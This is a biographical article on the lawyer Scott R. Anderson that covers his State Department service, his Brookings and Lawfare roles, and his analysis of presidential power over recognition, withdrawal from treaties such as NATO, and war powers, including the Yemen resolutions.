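# Scott R. Anderson: State Department lawyer, Brookings fellow and Lawfare senior editor

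## From government lawyer to Brookings and Lawfare

Scott R. Anderson is an American lawyer who specializes in foreign-relations law, the US law that divides power over foreign affairs among the president, Congress, the courts and the states. He is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, and the general counsel and a senior editor of Lawfare, an online publication about national security law. He also hosts Lawfare's weekly podcast, Rational Security. Much of his public work is about how far a president may go in war and diplomacy without Congress. He came to that subject as a State Department lawyer, a job he held from 2010 to 2015 and that included a little over a year at the US embassy in Baghdad.

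### Education and government service

Anderson graduated from the University of Virginia in 2006 with high honors in government and foreign affairs and a minor in Middle East studies. He graduated from Yale Law School in 2010, where he was a senior editor of the *Yale Law Journal* and co-director for policy of the Iraqi Refugee Assistance Project. His later official biographies omit the dates of his government posts, but his résumé on the Brookings website lists them by month (Anderson, 2017).

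In October 2010 he joined the Office of the Legal Adviser, which Monica Ager Jacobsen, one of its lawyers, described to Federal News Network as essentially the State Department's in-house attorneys. According to the department's *Practicing Law in the Office of the Legal Adviser* (2007), the office had about 175 permanent attorneys and each year hired 12 to 14 of nearly 1,000 applicants.

Most of these lawyers hold the title of attorney-adviser. Some work in regional offices that follow the department's geographic bureaus, and others work in functional offices that handle a subject such as treaties or arms control. They draft and interpret international agreements, statutes and executive orders, sit in on negotiations, and help the Justice Department with lawsuits that involve foreign policy. They typically change assignments every two or three years. Anderson moved somewhat faster, holding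 three assignments in just under five years.

His first assignment, until June 2012, was in the Office of International Claims and Investment Disputes. He prepared briefs for the Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal, an arbitral body in The Hague that has heard disputes between the two countries since the 1980s. He also managed programs for claims against Iraq and Libya, including compensation for American victims of terrorism. In his first year there, he was also executive director of the department's advisory committee of experts on international law.

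Anderson then served as legal adviser at the US embassy in Baghdad from June 2012 to August 2013. He counseled the ambassador and senior staff on the legal side of relations with Iraq, and led talks with senior Iraqi officials and bilateral negotiating teams. The posting was unusual because almost all of the office's attorneys work in Washington. An updated edition of the State Department's *Practicing Law in the Office of the Legal Adviser* lists standing legal positions at only four overseas or UN missions (Geneva, The Hague, Brussels and New York) and adds that the office occasionally supplies attorneys elsewhere. The timing also made the job demanding. US troops had been the main platform for American support to Iraq, but the United States had committed to withdrawing them by the end of 2011. The Council of American Ambassadors' *Iraq* recounts that the embassy had to take over that role.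 Anderson arrived about six months after the deadline.

He returned to Washington as an attorney-adviser for African and Near Eastern affairs and held the post until August 2015. He was lead attorney on Iraq, the Persian Gulf and Yemen. It was also in this post, rather than at the embassy, that he worked on the campaign against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014.

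Anderson's official Brookings biography, *Scott R. Anderson*, gives a longer list of subjects he handled "at various times". It includes economic sanctions, some matters in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, civil lawsuits over terrorism, and diplomatic and sovereign immunity, which shield diplomats and foreign states from another country's courts. He also helped represent the department in international arbitrations and in cases before the US Supreme Court. This mix is typical of a regional desk, where a lawyer may handle a sanctions question, a lawsuit and a military question about the same country in one week.

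The State Department assigns "use of force and war powers" to its lawyers for political-military affairs, and Anderson does not list a posting with that group. He was not the department's specialist in war powers, but encountered the subject through particular conflicts in the Middle East. His later writing on it draws on inside knowledge of how the executive branch works.

A government lawyer's portfolio also doesn't show what the lawyer thought. Christina Sanford, a State Department attorney then days from leaving government, described the job in a letter to the national security site Just Security, *On the Role of State Department Career Attorneys* (2025). Attorneys research, test the legal basis for an action and flag the risks, Sanford wrote, but "the attorneys do not decide." Senior officials do, sometimes against the advice. Sanford was defending colleagues against an article on the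 deportation of Venezuelans to El Salvador, and so had reason to stress the limits of the job. But the State Department's *Office of the Legal Adviser (L)* (2009), from its internal manual, gives the office much the same role, directing it to advise and represent the department and to bring "legal considerations to bear" on foreign policy. Privilege usually covers the advice itself, so Anderson's résumé shows which questions he worked on but not what he advised.

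After leaving the department, he clerked for a year for Judge Judith W. Rogers of the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many of the major cases against the federal government. He researched cases, helped prepare for oral argument and worked on draft opinions. From September 2016 to August 2017 he was at Harvard Law School and Harvard Kennedy School on an International Affairs Fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy organization.

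### Brookings, Columbia and the Congressional Study Group

Anderson joined Brookings in October 2017 as a David M. Rubenstein Fellow in its Governance Studies program. Five months later, in *Meet Scott Anderson, new Rubenstein Fellow in the Governance Studies Program*, he told Hoban (2018) that the growing American use of force overseas was among the most important issues of the day. He thought many of the operations were reasonable responses to real threats, but that the legal and institutional mechanisms for holding them to public account had not kept up. He was already working on proposals to reform those mechanisms. One of the two books he recommended to listeners was Reinhold Niebuhr's *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, which a professor had urged him to read in his first week of college. He valued its attempt to reconcile ethics with how governments behave.

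His later titles are harder to date. The National Press Foundation introduced him as a visiting fellow at Brookings when he briefed journalists on sanctions in October 2022. Brookings' *Scott R. Anderson* listed him as a fellow in March 2026 and as a senior fellow by July 2026. The promotion probably became public in the spring, because Lawfare's *Scott R. Anderson*, a staff biography, gave the new title in June.

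The notes beneath his Lawfare articles and podcast episodes don't reliably show which title Anderson held at the time, because Lawfare updates them after publication. He is listed as a senior fellow under an episode from September 2024, a year and a half before Brookings gave him that title, but as a fellow under one from September 2025.

He is also a non-resident senior fellow at Columbia Law School in New York, according to the school's *National Security Law Program Senior Fellows*. The role was more hands-on at first. According to an undated profile, *Scott Anderson*, he wrote academic and policy papers there, helped develop new seminars and mentored students who wanted careers in national security, while working part time at Brookings under an arrangement between the two institutions. That arrangement may explain the "visiting" in his 2022 Brookings title. He has taught at Columbia and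 at the Georgetown University Law Center, where he was an adjunct professor during his Rubenstein fellowship, according to *Scott Anderson*, a guest biography from the public radio program To the Best of Our Knowledge.

Brookings adds that he has advised unnamed national political campaigns and served as a consultant and expert witness in litigation. The radio biography also lists a fellowship with the Truman National Security Project, a Democratic-leaning network. He has also spoken to conservative audiences, including on a panel about economic warfare held by the Federalist Society, the main organization of conservative lawyers in the United States.

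Anderson's Brookings work reaches Congress most directly through a seminar for its staff. According to Brookings' *Congressional Study Group on Foreign Relations and National Security*, Anderson organizes the seminar and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, funds it. At monthly sessions, outside academics and practitioners make opening remarks on one topic, and the staff then spend most of the time on questions and discussion. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Any congressional employee may join, including those at legislative agencies such as the Congressional Research Service.

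The first of the 52 sessions that Brookings lists took place in the Capitol on February 28, 2020. It covered the president's constitutional power to use force, a current issue after the American airstrike that killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani. The group began meeting online in April. It has since covered executive agreements, control of nuclear weapons, sanctions, domestic troop deployments and undersea cables, and it returned to Iran twice in the spring of 2026. In July 2026 it spent half a day on what a lawsuit over an attempted withdrawal from NATO might look like. Anderson convenes the group but others do much of the talking, so outsiders can learn little about his own opinions from it. The choice of topics does show which problems he thought congressional staff would need to understand, often before those problems reached a court.

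### Lawfare and Rational Security

Lawfare began as a blog in September 2010. Its founders were Benjamin Wittes, a former editorial writer at the *Washington Post*, and two law professors, Robert Chesney and Jack Goldsmith. Goldsmith had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions state the executive branch's official view of the law. The nonprofit Lawfare Institute now publishes Lawfare in cooperation with Brookings. Lawfare describes itself as non-partisan, offers everything for free, and aims to publish work with academic depth as quickly as news outlets do. Its staff editors and correspondents work with outside contributors, many of them current or former officials.

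Lawfare's closeness to government is a source of both its expertise and the main complaint against it. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius has praised it as fair-minded, while the journalist Glenn Greenwald has accused it of a courtier's deference to people in power. Anderson, who spent years at the State Department, has the government background typical of Lawfare authors.

He is Lawfare's general counsel and one of its several senior editors. He told Hoban that, as an editor, he spent much of his time ensuring good coverage of major developments in national security law and policy. He also writes regularly for the site. As general counsel, he is responsible for the organization's own legal affairs, a role separate from the legal analysis it publishes. Biographies from his earlier years at Lawfare call him "counsel".

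The podcast Rational Security began in September 2015. Wittes, the journalist Shane Harris and the Middle East scholar Tamara Cofman Wittes ended the original run with a farewell episode on July 21, 2021. Patja (2021), in *Rational Security*, announced it as the last "at least in our current form". The new version premiered on September 8, 2021. Anderson (2021), in *Rational Security 2.0*, described how he and his co-hosts Quinta Jurecic and Alan Rozenshtein brought back the "deposed" Wittes for a mock show trial over the crimes of the last regime. Jurecic was a Lawfare editor, and Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who had worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division.

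The hosts joke, but they follow a steady format. They discuss about three of the week's national security stories, usually with a guest, and then each person closes with an "object lesson", such as a book, a film or a beer. The premiere covered the Taliban's new government, the Biden administration's border policies and a summer of fires and floods. Patja (2021), in *The Lawfare Podcast*, called the show "more casual and freewheeling" than Lawfare's main podcast. Anderson's remarks on it are best treated as first reactions to the news and given less weight than his written legal analysis.

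The trio lasted about three years, with some absences, including a leave of a few months that Rozenshtein took in the autumn of 2023. On September 12, 2024, the show restarted as "RatSec 2.1", with Anderson and a changing group of Lawfare colleagues in place of the fixed panel (Anderson, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Rational Security*). The first were Kevin Frazier, Eugenia Lostri and Wittes. Jurecic and Rozenshtein still appeared from time to time in 2025. For the tenth anniversary, on September 17, 2025, the show reunited hosts from both earlier line-ups, now billed as "co-hosts emeritus" (Anderson, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Rational Security*). By then Anderson was the only regular host left from the 2021 relaunch.

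### The legal background

The Constitution divides the powers that Anderson writes about between Congress and the president. Congress declares war, raises and funds the armed forces, and regulates foreign commerce. The president commands those forces, receives foreign ambassadors, and makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. This leaves many questions open, such as whether a president may order a limited airstrike without a vote in Congress or withdraw from a treaty that the Senate approved.

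Judges could answer such questions but seldom do. A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy, and members of Congress who object to a president's policy usually cannot show one. Judges also decline to decide "political questions", disputes they think the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. A military operation may also end before an appeal is decided. Courts intervene more readily when a policy directly affects identifiable people, businesses or states. In November 2025 Anderson's study group held a special session because two of its earlier topics, tariffs and the deployment of troops inside the United States, had reached the Supreme Court.

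When courts do not rule on a legal question, executive branch lawyers do most of the interpreting. Agencies treat the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel as binding, and its lawyers cite earlier opinions and past military operations much as a judge cites precedent. The Office of the Legal Adviser represents the State Department in the interagency meetings where officials work through legal concerns. In its summary of a September 2020 study group session, Brookings wrote that the executive branch's legal views play "a dominant role" in determining when a president believes he may use force. These views do not bind Congress or the courts, and the people who write them work for the president whose power they are assessing. Lawmakers may not see the reasoning, and the 2020 session dealt with decades of congressional efforts to make presidents disclose the legal basis for their uses of force.

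The president's position is weakest when Congress has already legislated to the contrary. The standard account comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson reasoned that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the two branches may share authority and much depends on circumstances. When the president defies the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus any powers Congress has over the matter. To prevail, he must in effect show that the Constitution puts the decision beyond Congress's control. The Supreme Court has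 since adopted this framework.

The mill owners got a ruling because they could sue the government for taking their property. When nobody can sue, executive-branch lawyers apply Jackson's test themselves. If a statute appears to forbid what the president wants to do, they can read it narrowly so that there is no conflict, or argue that Congress had no power to impose the limit. Administrations have used both arguments against the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that restricts military operations Congress has not authorized.

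## Presidential power over recognition, treaties and federal agencies

Anderson's first articles at Brookings dealt with the Middle East, the region he had covered at the State Department. He told Hoban in March 2018 that he spent a fair amount of his time responding to developments there. By then he had published "The constitutional context for Iraq's latest crisis" and several pieces on Jerusalem, including "How to move the U.S. embassy to Jerusalem". The Jerusalem dispute raised a question that recurs in his later work, namely what happens when Congress legislates on a foreign affairs decision that the president believes is his alone.

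### Jerusalem and the recognition power

Recognition is a government's formal acceptance of another state or government as legitimate, including its claims to territory. For nearly 70 years, American presidents declined to recognize any country's sovereignty over Jerusalem. They kept the US embassy in Tel Aviv because opening an embassy in a city generally signals that the city belongs to the host state. Congress wanted the embassy moved to Jerusalem.

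Anderson and Schwartz (2017), in *On Waiving the Jerusalem Embassy Act (or Not)*, explained how Congress had used State Department funding to press for an embassy in Jerusalem. Under the original 1995 bill, the department could commit only half of its 1999 budget for buildings abroad until it reported that the embassy had opened. The Clinton administration threatened a veto, and the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Constitution gave the president exclusive authority over diplomatic relations, so Congress could not use a funding limit to direct where an embassy went. Congress then added a waiver that let the president suspend the limit for six months at a time by reporting that this was necessary to protect national security. Every president from Bill Clinton onward used the waiver.

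Some of the law's sponsors had meant the waiver for emergencies only, but Anderson and Schwartz thought it was much easier to use. Under the text, the president only had to certify that the spending limit would harm national security, not that moving the embassy would, as many commentators assumed. The restricted money helped pay for embassy security systems, so almost any president could make that finding in good faith.

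They also thought the constitutional objection had grown stronger since 1995 because of *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*. In 2002 Congress passed a law letting American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to comply, and the parents of a boy born there sued. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with the department. It held that the president alone can recognize foreign states and their borders, relying partly on his constitutional duty to receive ambassadors. It also held that Congress could not make him contradict his own position in an official document.

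The president had therefore won a rare victory at the "lowest ebb" of his authority. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. But the majority declined to endorse the government's broader claim to exclusive control over diplomacy, which was closer to the Office of Legal Counsel's 1995 position. The ruling does not support a president who refuses to move an embassy unless the embassy's location amounts to recognition.

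Anderson and Schwartz did not expect President Donald Trump to test the point, because letting the waiver lapse and then ignoring the spending limit would invite a lawsuit and put the recognition power at risk for little gain. They concluded that a lapsed waiver would probably mean he intended to move the embassy. On December 6, 2017, Trump recognized Jerusalem as Israel's capital. He also signed the waiver while beginning the embassy move, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *What Does President Trump's Decision on Jerusalem Mean for Israeli-Palestinian Peace?* (2017). Anderson and Schwartz had noted that the law allowed this, but they did not include it among the outcomes they told readers to watch for. The embassy opened in Jerusalem in May 2018.

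In *The White House's Ambiguous Jerusalem Policy*, Anderson (2017) then introduced Lawfare's readers to his *Foreign Policy* article on what Trump had actually recognized. He argued there that the speech and proclamation were full of caveats and omissions. He read these as a hedge that let the administration avoid the most controversial implications of its decision, and he warned that vagueness carried its own risks while protests were spreading. The International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, also found it unclear which part of the city the United States now regarded as Israeli territory.

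Others thought the meaning was plain. The Foundation for Middle East Peace wrote that the proclamation had "obliterated" the old policy, and that claims of continuity defied common sense. Anderson also described the decision as a reversal of decades of policy, but he objected that the administration had not explained what the new policy was. A commentary in Fortune (2017) argued instead that the decision "was not really Trump's to make" because the 1995 law had already settled it. That is hard to reconcile with *Zivotofsky*, because if only the president can recognize Jerusalem as Israel's capital, Congress could not have done it for him.

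### Leaving treaties without Congress

No comparable ruling settles whether a president may withdraw from a treaty on his own. The Constitution covers how treaties are made but not how they end. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress generally shared the power to end treaties in the nineteenth century. When Congress called for ending a treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that both he and the president had a duty to comply. In 1899, President William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own, and over the next century unilateral withdrawals became normal.

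The Supreme Court has considered the question once, in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), after President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan. It threw out the case without deciding who had the power to end the treaty. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early to decide, because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president.

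Anderson accepts the mainstream view that a president may unilaterally withdraw from a treaty if its terms allow it and Congress has not objected. His argument concerns cases where Congress has objected. He made an early version of it in *Why Withdrawing from the INF Treaty Might Be Unconstitutional* (Defense One, 2019). The INF Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Russia had violated it, and the Trump administration suspended American compliance and began a six-month withdrawal process.

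Anderson treated suspending the treaty and withdrawing from it as two separate legal acts. Congress had endorsed suspension, which would let the United States match any Russian violation and would end if Russia complied again. It had never endorsed withdrawal, and several of its measures to bring Russia back into compliance would be pointless without a treaty. Anderson inferred that Congress opposed withdrawal. He advised the administration to ask Congress to confirm that it had no objection to withdrawal, or else to stop at suspension.

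The argument was weak where it inferred that Congress opposed withdrawal. Anderson acknowledged that Congress had never said so explicitly, and the Congressional Research Service does not count any law before 2023 as formally opposing withdrawal from a particular treaty. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, and no court ever tested the theory.

The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the president to notify it at least 120 days before telling the other members that the United States would leave. In *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?*, Anderson and Vaddi (2020) warned that Trump might not feel bound by such limits. Trump announced the withdrawal in 2020 without giving Congress the required notice.

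In December 2020 the Office of Legal Counsel defended this decision in an opinion arguing that withdrawal from treaties is an exclusive presidential power that Congress cannot restrict, which would make the notice requirement unconstitutional. Earlier administrations had claimed only that a president could leave treaties when Congress had not restricted him. Nobody challenged the withdrawal in court.

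### The law on leaving NATO

Anderson was most concerned about the treaty that created NATO. Under its Article 13, a member may leave one year after giving notice, so a president could start and finish the process within a single term. John Bolton, a former national security adviser to Trump, said in 2022 that Trump had almost withdrawn at the alliance's 2018 summit. In response, Anderson's *Congress Still Needs to Protect America's NATO Membership* (Defense One, 2022) asked Congress to forbid withdrawal without its approval, ban spending on any attempt, and authorize a lawsuit in advance. It also asked Congress to consider letting private parties sue, such as service members and Americans with relatives in Europe, and suggested that the Biden administration repeal or narrow the 2020 opinion.

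Congress adopted the first two ideas in December 2023, in Section 1250A of the annual defense law. The president "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" the United States from the treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. The section also bars the use of federal funds for any of these steps and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. Its sponsors were Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who is now Trump's secretary of state. In *What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO*, Anderson (2024) wrote that the section grew out of a proposal he first made in Lawfare. According to Lawfare, his colleagues there call it the "Anderson Saves NATO" provision.

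Anderson believes the section would help a legal challenge in two ways. First, it makes a court more likely to hear the case. Congress as a whole has now opposed the president, which meets Powell's objection in *Goldwater*, and the Supreme Court has since become less willing to treat a conflict between a president and a statute as a political question. Second, the president's power would be at its lowest ebb if he left anyway. He would have to persuade the court that the Constitution gives him exclusive power to withdraw from treaties, although its text does not mention the subject and Congress took part in such decisions for more than a century. Anderson thinks this would be much harder than the 2020 opinion suggested, but he does not predict that the challenge would certainly succeed.

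Defenders of presidential power reply that the president speaks for the country abroad and takes the final step in making a treaty after the Senate consents. They also compare treaties to appointments, since the president can often fire senior officials without asking the Senate, even though it had to approve them. And in *Zivotofsky*, the Supreme Court sided with the president over a statute on a foreign-affairs question. That precedent probably helps the government less than it first appears, because the Court tied its ruling to recognition, and leaving a defense alliance does not involve recognizing anyone.

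Legal scholars also disagree. Persuasion's *Can Congress Prevent Trump From Exiting NATO?* contrasts Anderson with Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, who denied in 2018 that presidents have any general power to withdraw from international agreements on their own. It also cites Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether legislation could stop a NATO exit, but agreed that such legislation would make a court much more likely to rule on the merits.

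### Who could sue

A court can rule only if somebody has standing, and Congress left out the authorization to sue that Anderson wanted. The Senate's version of Section 1250A authorized a lawsuit on behalf of Congress, but negotiators removed that part, apparently at the House's request. According to Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 session of Anderson's study group, the negotiators had to drop the language or lose the whole provision.

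In 2024 Anderson suggested that Congress could still authorize a suit in a separate measure and that, if this proved impossible, either chamber might sue by itself. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled in 2020 that the House could challenge Trump's spending on a border wall, because a president who ignores a funding limit takes away each chamber's power to block spending. The Supreme Court later vacated the decision for unrelated reasons. Anderson thought the same reasoning would apply to Section 1250A because it also contains a funding limit. He preferred that the Senate act, because it can adopt a standing order that lasts from one Congress to the next, while the House would have to renew its authorization every two years.

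The experts at the 2026 session said that courts seem to require Congress to show an injury to its constitutional powers, so a violation of the statute may not be enough. This is a problem because many participants considered the statute their best argument. They also discussed a theory Anderson had described in 2024, in which 34 senators would sue because they had enough votes to block a withdrawal. Those senators would have to argue that the Constitution always requires a two-thirds vote, and therefore that Section 1250A is partly unconstitutional, because it also allows withdrawal by ordinary legislation.

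Private plaintiffs might have an easier time. The participants identified Americans who work directly for NATO, probably fewer than 100 people, whose jobs depend on US membership. They also named defense contractors with NATO agreements and the state of Virginia, where a university and the city of Norfolk appear to hold contracts with a NATO command. All of these could show more concrete losses than the service members and relatives Anderson suggested in 2022, although the contractors might not want to sue the administration.

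Section 1250A remains in force, and the question has become more pressing. In April 2026 Trump said he was strongly considering leaving NATO, partly because some allies had restricted American use of their bases and airspace for strikes on Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026). On September 24 Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act. The bill would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal, and any attempt to withdraw would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to Raufoglu's *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill* (2026). It would also speed up judicial review, which would help only if a court agreed to hear the case.

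Senior officials told Raufoglu that the administration had "no plans" to abandon its allies. Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Florida on November 25, and NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) called the meeting "outstanding".

Even a successful lawsuit would protect only formal membership. Anderson cautioned that a president could almost certainly refuse to send troops to defend an ally, and could delay much of the aid Congress ordered. He still thought membership was worth protecting, because officials could keep working together in the meantime and a later president might honor the commitment.

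### Closing USAID

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. Congress had written the agency into law in 1998. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland, Theodore Chuang, found that the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution, partly because it usurped Congress's authority over the agency. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later, and in July the State Department took over the agency's remaining aid programs.

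Related lawsuits over aid money bear on Anderson's plan for NATO. Organizations that had lost grants sued to make the administration spend what Congress had appropriated. Because they had lost money, standing was not their main difficulty. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them, reasoning that they could not turn a dispute about spending statutes into a constitutional claim. The next month the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while the litigation continued.

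If the House or Senate sued over a withdrawal from NATO, it would argue that the president had violated both a spending limit and the Constitution. Government lawyers could cite the August ruling in reply, but the cases would differ in two ways. The grant recipients were private organizations, whereas the House or Senate would be defending its own power over spending. A president leaving NATO would also be claiming constitutional authority to override the statute.

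## Arguments about war powers, 2018 to 2025

On war powers, Anderson has more often dealt with presidents who interpret a statute so that it does not apply than with presidents who openly defy one, which was his worry in the treaty disputes. He told Hoban in 2018 that the War Powers Resolution was one of the mechanisms that had not kept up with how the United States used force. Congress had authorized many kinds of military aid and cooperation that did not clearly fall under the resolution, even though they did much to shape American policy overseas.

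### The missing war powers report

Congress and the public often did not know what legal authority a president was claiming. In December 2016 the outgoing Obama administration published a 66-page report on the legal and policy rules it followed when using force. A year later Congress made such reports mandatory. The Trump administration sent Congress an update in March 2018 but did not publish even the unclassified part, so private citizens had to read a paper copy at a congressional committee. Murphy and Anderson (2018) summarized it in *We Read the New War Powers Report So You Don't Have To* a few hours before the *New York Times* put a copy online.

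In December 2019 Congress required a new edition of the war powers report every March 1 and told the administration to publish the unclassified part. The first deadline passed without a report. Trump had hinted that executive privilege might protect some of the information. In Defense One's *Where is Trump's Missing War Powers Report?* (2020), Anderson responded that presidents do not traditionally use privilege to withhold their interpretations of the law, and that it could not excuse the failure to file even a partial report. He added that private citizens might be able to sue because Congress had ordered publication.

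In *We Filed Suit Over Trump's Missing War Powers Report* (2020), Anderson and Wittes announced on June 9 that they had sued over the report. *Trump Administration Releases Overdue War Powers Report in Response to Lawsuit* (2020) reported that the administration released the unclassified part on October 20. But in Tabatabai, Anderson and colleagues' podcast *The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Anderson said that the second Trump administration had failed to publish the report due in March 2025. By then, Congress had barred the secretary of defense from spending more than 75 percent of his travel budget until the Pentagon submitted several overdue items, including reports required by the war powers reporting law.

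### How the War Powers Resolution works

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto, after his administration continued military operations in and around Vietnam despite growing congressional objections. The law tells the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, but does not say what counts as consultation. It imposes more precise duties once forces are involved.

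A president who sends forces into actual or clearly imminent hostilities without authorization must report to Congress within 48 hours. The report starts the 60-day clock, which also starts if the president fails to file it. When the time runs out, the president must end the operation unless Congress has authorized it, has extended the deadline or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

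All of this depends on the word "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House committee that worked on the bill preferred it to "armed conflict" because it was broader and would cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, however, senior lawyers at the State and Defense Departments told Congress they understood hostilities to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy forces. Later executive branch opinions excluded sporadic attacks on troops stationed abroad. If the president's lawyers conclude that an operation does not amount to hostilities, the president has no duty to report it and the clock does not start.

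Congress also gave itself a way to stop an operation before the deadline. The president had to withdraw the forces if both chambers passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to him for his signature. Priority procedures set a timetable for debating and voting on such a resolution, so that party leaders could not ignore it and a minority of senators could not block it.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar "legislative veto" in an immigration law. It held that a measure has legal effect only if Congress presents it to the president for signature or veto. A concurrent resolution ordering a withdrawal skips that step, so it is probably not binding. Congress responded by creating priority procedures, only in the Senate, for joint resolutions, which do go to the president. In practice, opponents of a military operation now needed two-thirds instead of a simple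 majority in both chambers to overcome a veto. Anderson noted in 2019 that Congress had overridden only seven vetoes on any subject in the previous 20 years.

### The Yemen votes

Anderson's most detailed study of these procedures concerns Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition intervened against the Houthi rebels in 2015. The United States refueled the coalition's aircraft, shared intelligence and gave military advice. This support did not involve American forces exchanging fire with the Houthis, so the Obama administration did not report it as hostilities. Anderson described how members of Congress who opposed the support used the War Powers Resolution anyway in "Yemen and the Limits of Congressional War Powers", his 2019 contribution to Bridgeman, Pomper and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*.

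Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, began in September 2017 by introducing a concurrent resolution. It would probably have had no legal force after *Chadha*, but it qualified for priority procedures, so Khanna could threaten to force a vote. He gave up the threat in exchange for a debate on a nonbinding resolution, which said that Congress had not authorized American involvement in the war against the Houthis. The House passed the nonbinding resolution by 366 to 30.

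Senators Bernie Sanders, Mike Lee and Chris Murphy followed with a joint resolution, S.J. Res. 54. In March 2018 the Senate voted 55–44 to set it aside. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had promised hearings and a separate bill on Yemen to win that vote. The bill's main provision became law that August as part of the annual defense act. It cut off money for refueling unless the administration certified that certain conditions had been met. The administration did so once, although almost all of the State Department's own experts thought the certification was not credible. It ended the refueling within months, so it did not have to certify again.

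In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and many Republicans were unhappy with how Trump handled the case. The Senate voted 63–37 in November to move S.J. Res. 54 out of committee and passed it 56–41 on December 13. It was the first such resolution to pass the full Senate under the 1983 procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). But House Republican leaders had blocked Khanna's latest version by attaching a rule change to a vote on an unrelated farm bill, and the Senate's resolution expired with that Congress in January.

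The day before it passed the resolution, the Senate had voted 96–3 to require that amendments to such measures be "germane", or closely related to their subject. The House, now under Democratic control, passed its own Yemen resolution in February 2019, but Republicans had added an amendment about antisemitism, which Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell said disqualified the resolution from priority procedures. The Senate therefore started again with S.J. Res. 7 and passed it 54–46 in March. The House approved it 247–175 on April 4. Congress had never before passed legislation directing a president to withdraw from a foreign conflict. Trump (2019) vetoed it on April 16, calling it "unnecessary and dangerous", and on May 2 the Senate voted 53–45 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed.

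Even if it had become law, the resolution might have changed little. It told Trump to remove American forces from "hostilities" in Yemen, but his administration denied that they were in any. A joint resolution can change the meaning of a word in an earlier law, and this one defined hostilities to include refueling. But the refueling had already stopped. Anderson suspected that the germaneness rule had discouraged the resolution's sponsors from adding other kinds of support to the definition.

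He still thought it had been worth forcing the votes. Party leaders usually control which bills reach the floor, and most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, but priority procedures let a few members make all their colleagues take a public position. The Yemen votes united the Democrats, won over some Republicans and made the others defend an unpopular war. Anderson believed the pressure helped end the refueling and led the administration to push harder for a ceasefire.

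The evidence is strongest for the refueling, because the certification requirement grew out of Corker's promise. It is weaker for the ceasefire, because outrage over Khashoggi was also putting pressure on both governments. In a footnote, Anderson also identified a limit to the strategy. Lawmakers who vote for a measure everyone expects to have no effect may be unwilling to vote for one that would work, so a president has less reason to fear the next vote.

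### Whether to reform the law

Anderson based his proposals on what had worked over Yemen. Congress could extend priority procedures to more kinds of military activity and let joint resolutions propose more kinds of response. It could also create a procedure for attaching a measure with majority support to a large annual bill that a president would find hard to veto. It could limit presidents more directly by defining hostilities, putting expiration dates on authorizations and authorizing lawsuits on its own behalf. He thought Congress should set such conditions when it first authorizes an operation, because a president who wants the authorization can't easily refuse them.

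Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, argued in the same roundtable that a broad reform of the law was neither workable nor necessary. Presidents have gained power partly because Congress does not want it. Members gain little from voting on a war and can lose a lot if it goes badly, so Waxman doubted that they would bind themselves to hold more votes. He also thought that conflicts vary too much for one legal threshold, since a cyberattack, a drone campaign and support for an ally's war raise different questions. He wanted Congress to make better use of hearings and spending bills, and to keep examining a war after authorizing it. He noted that congressional approval of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had not prevented a serious mistake.

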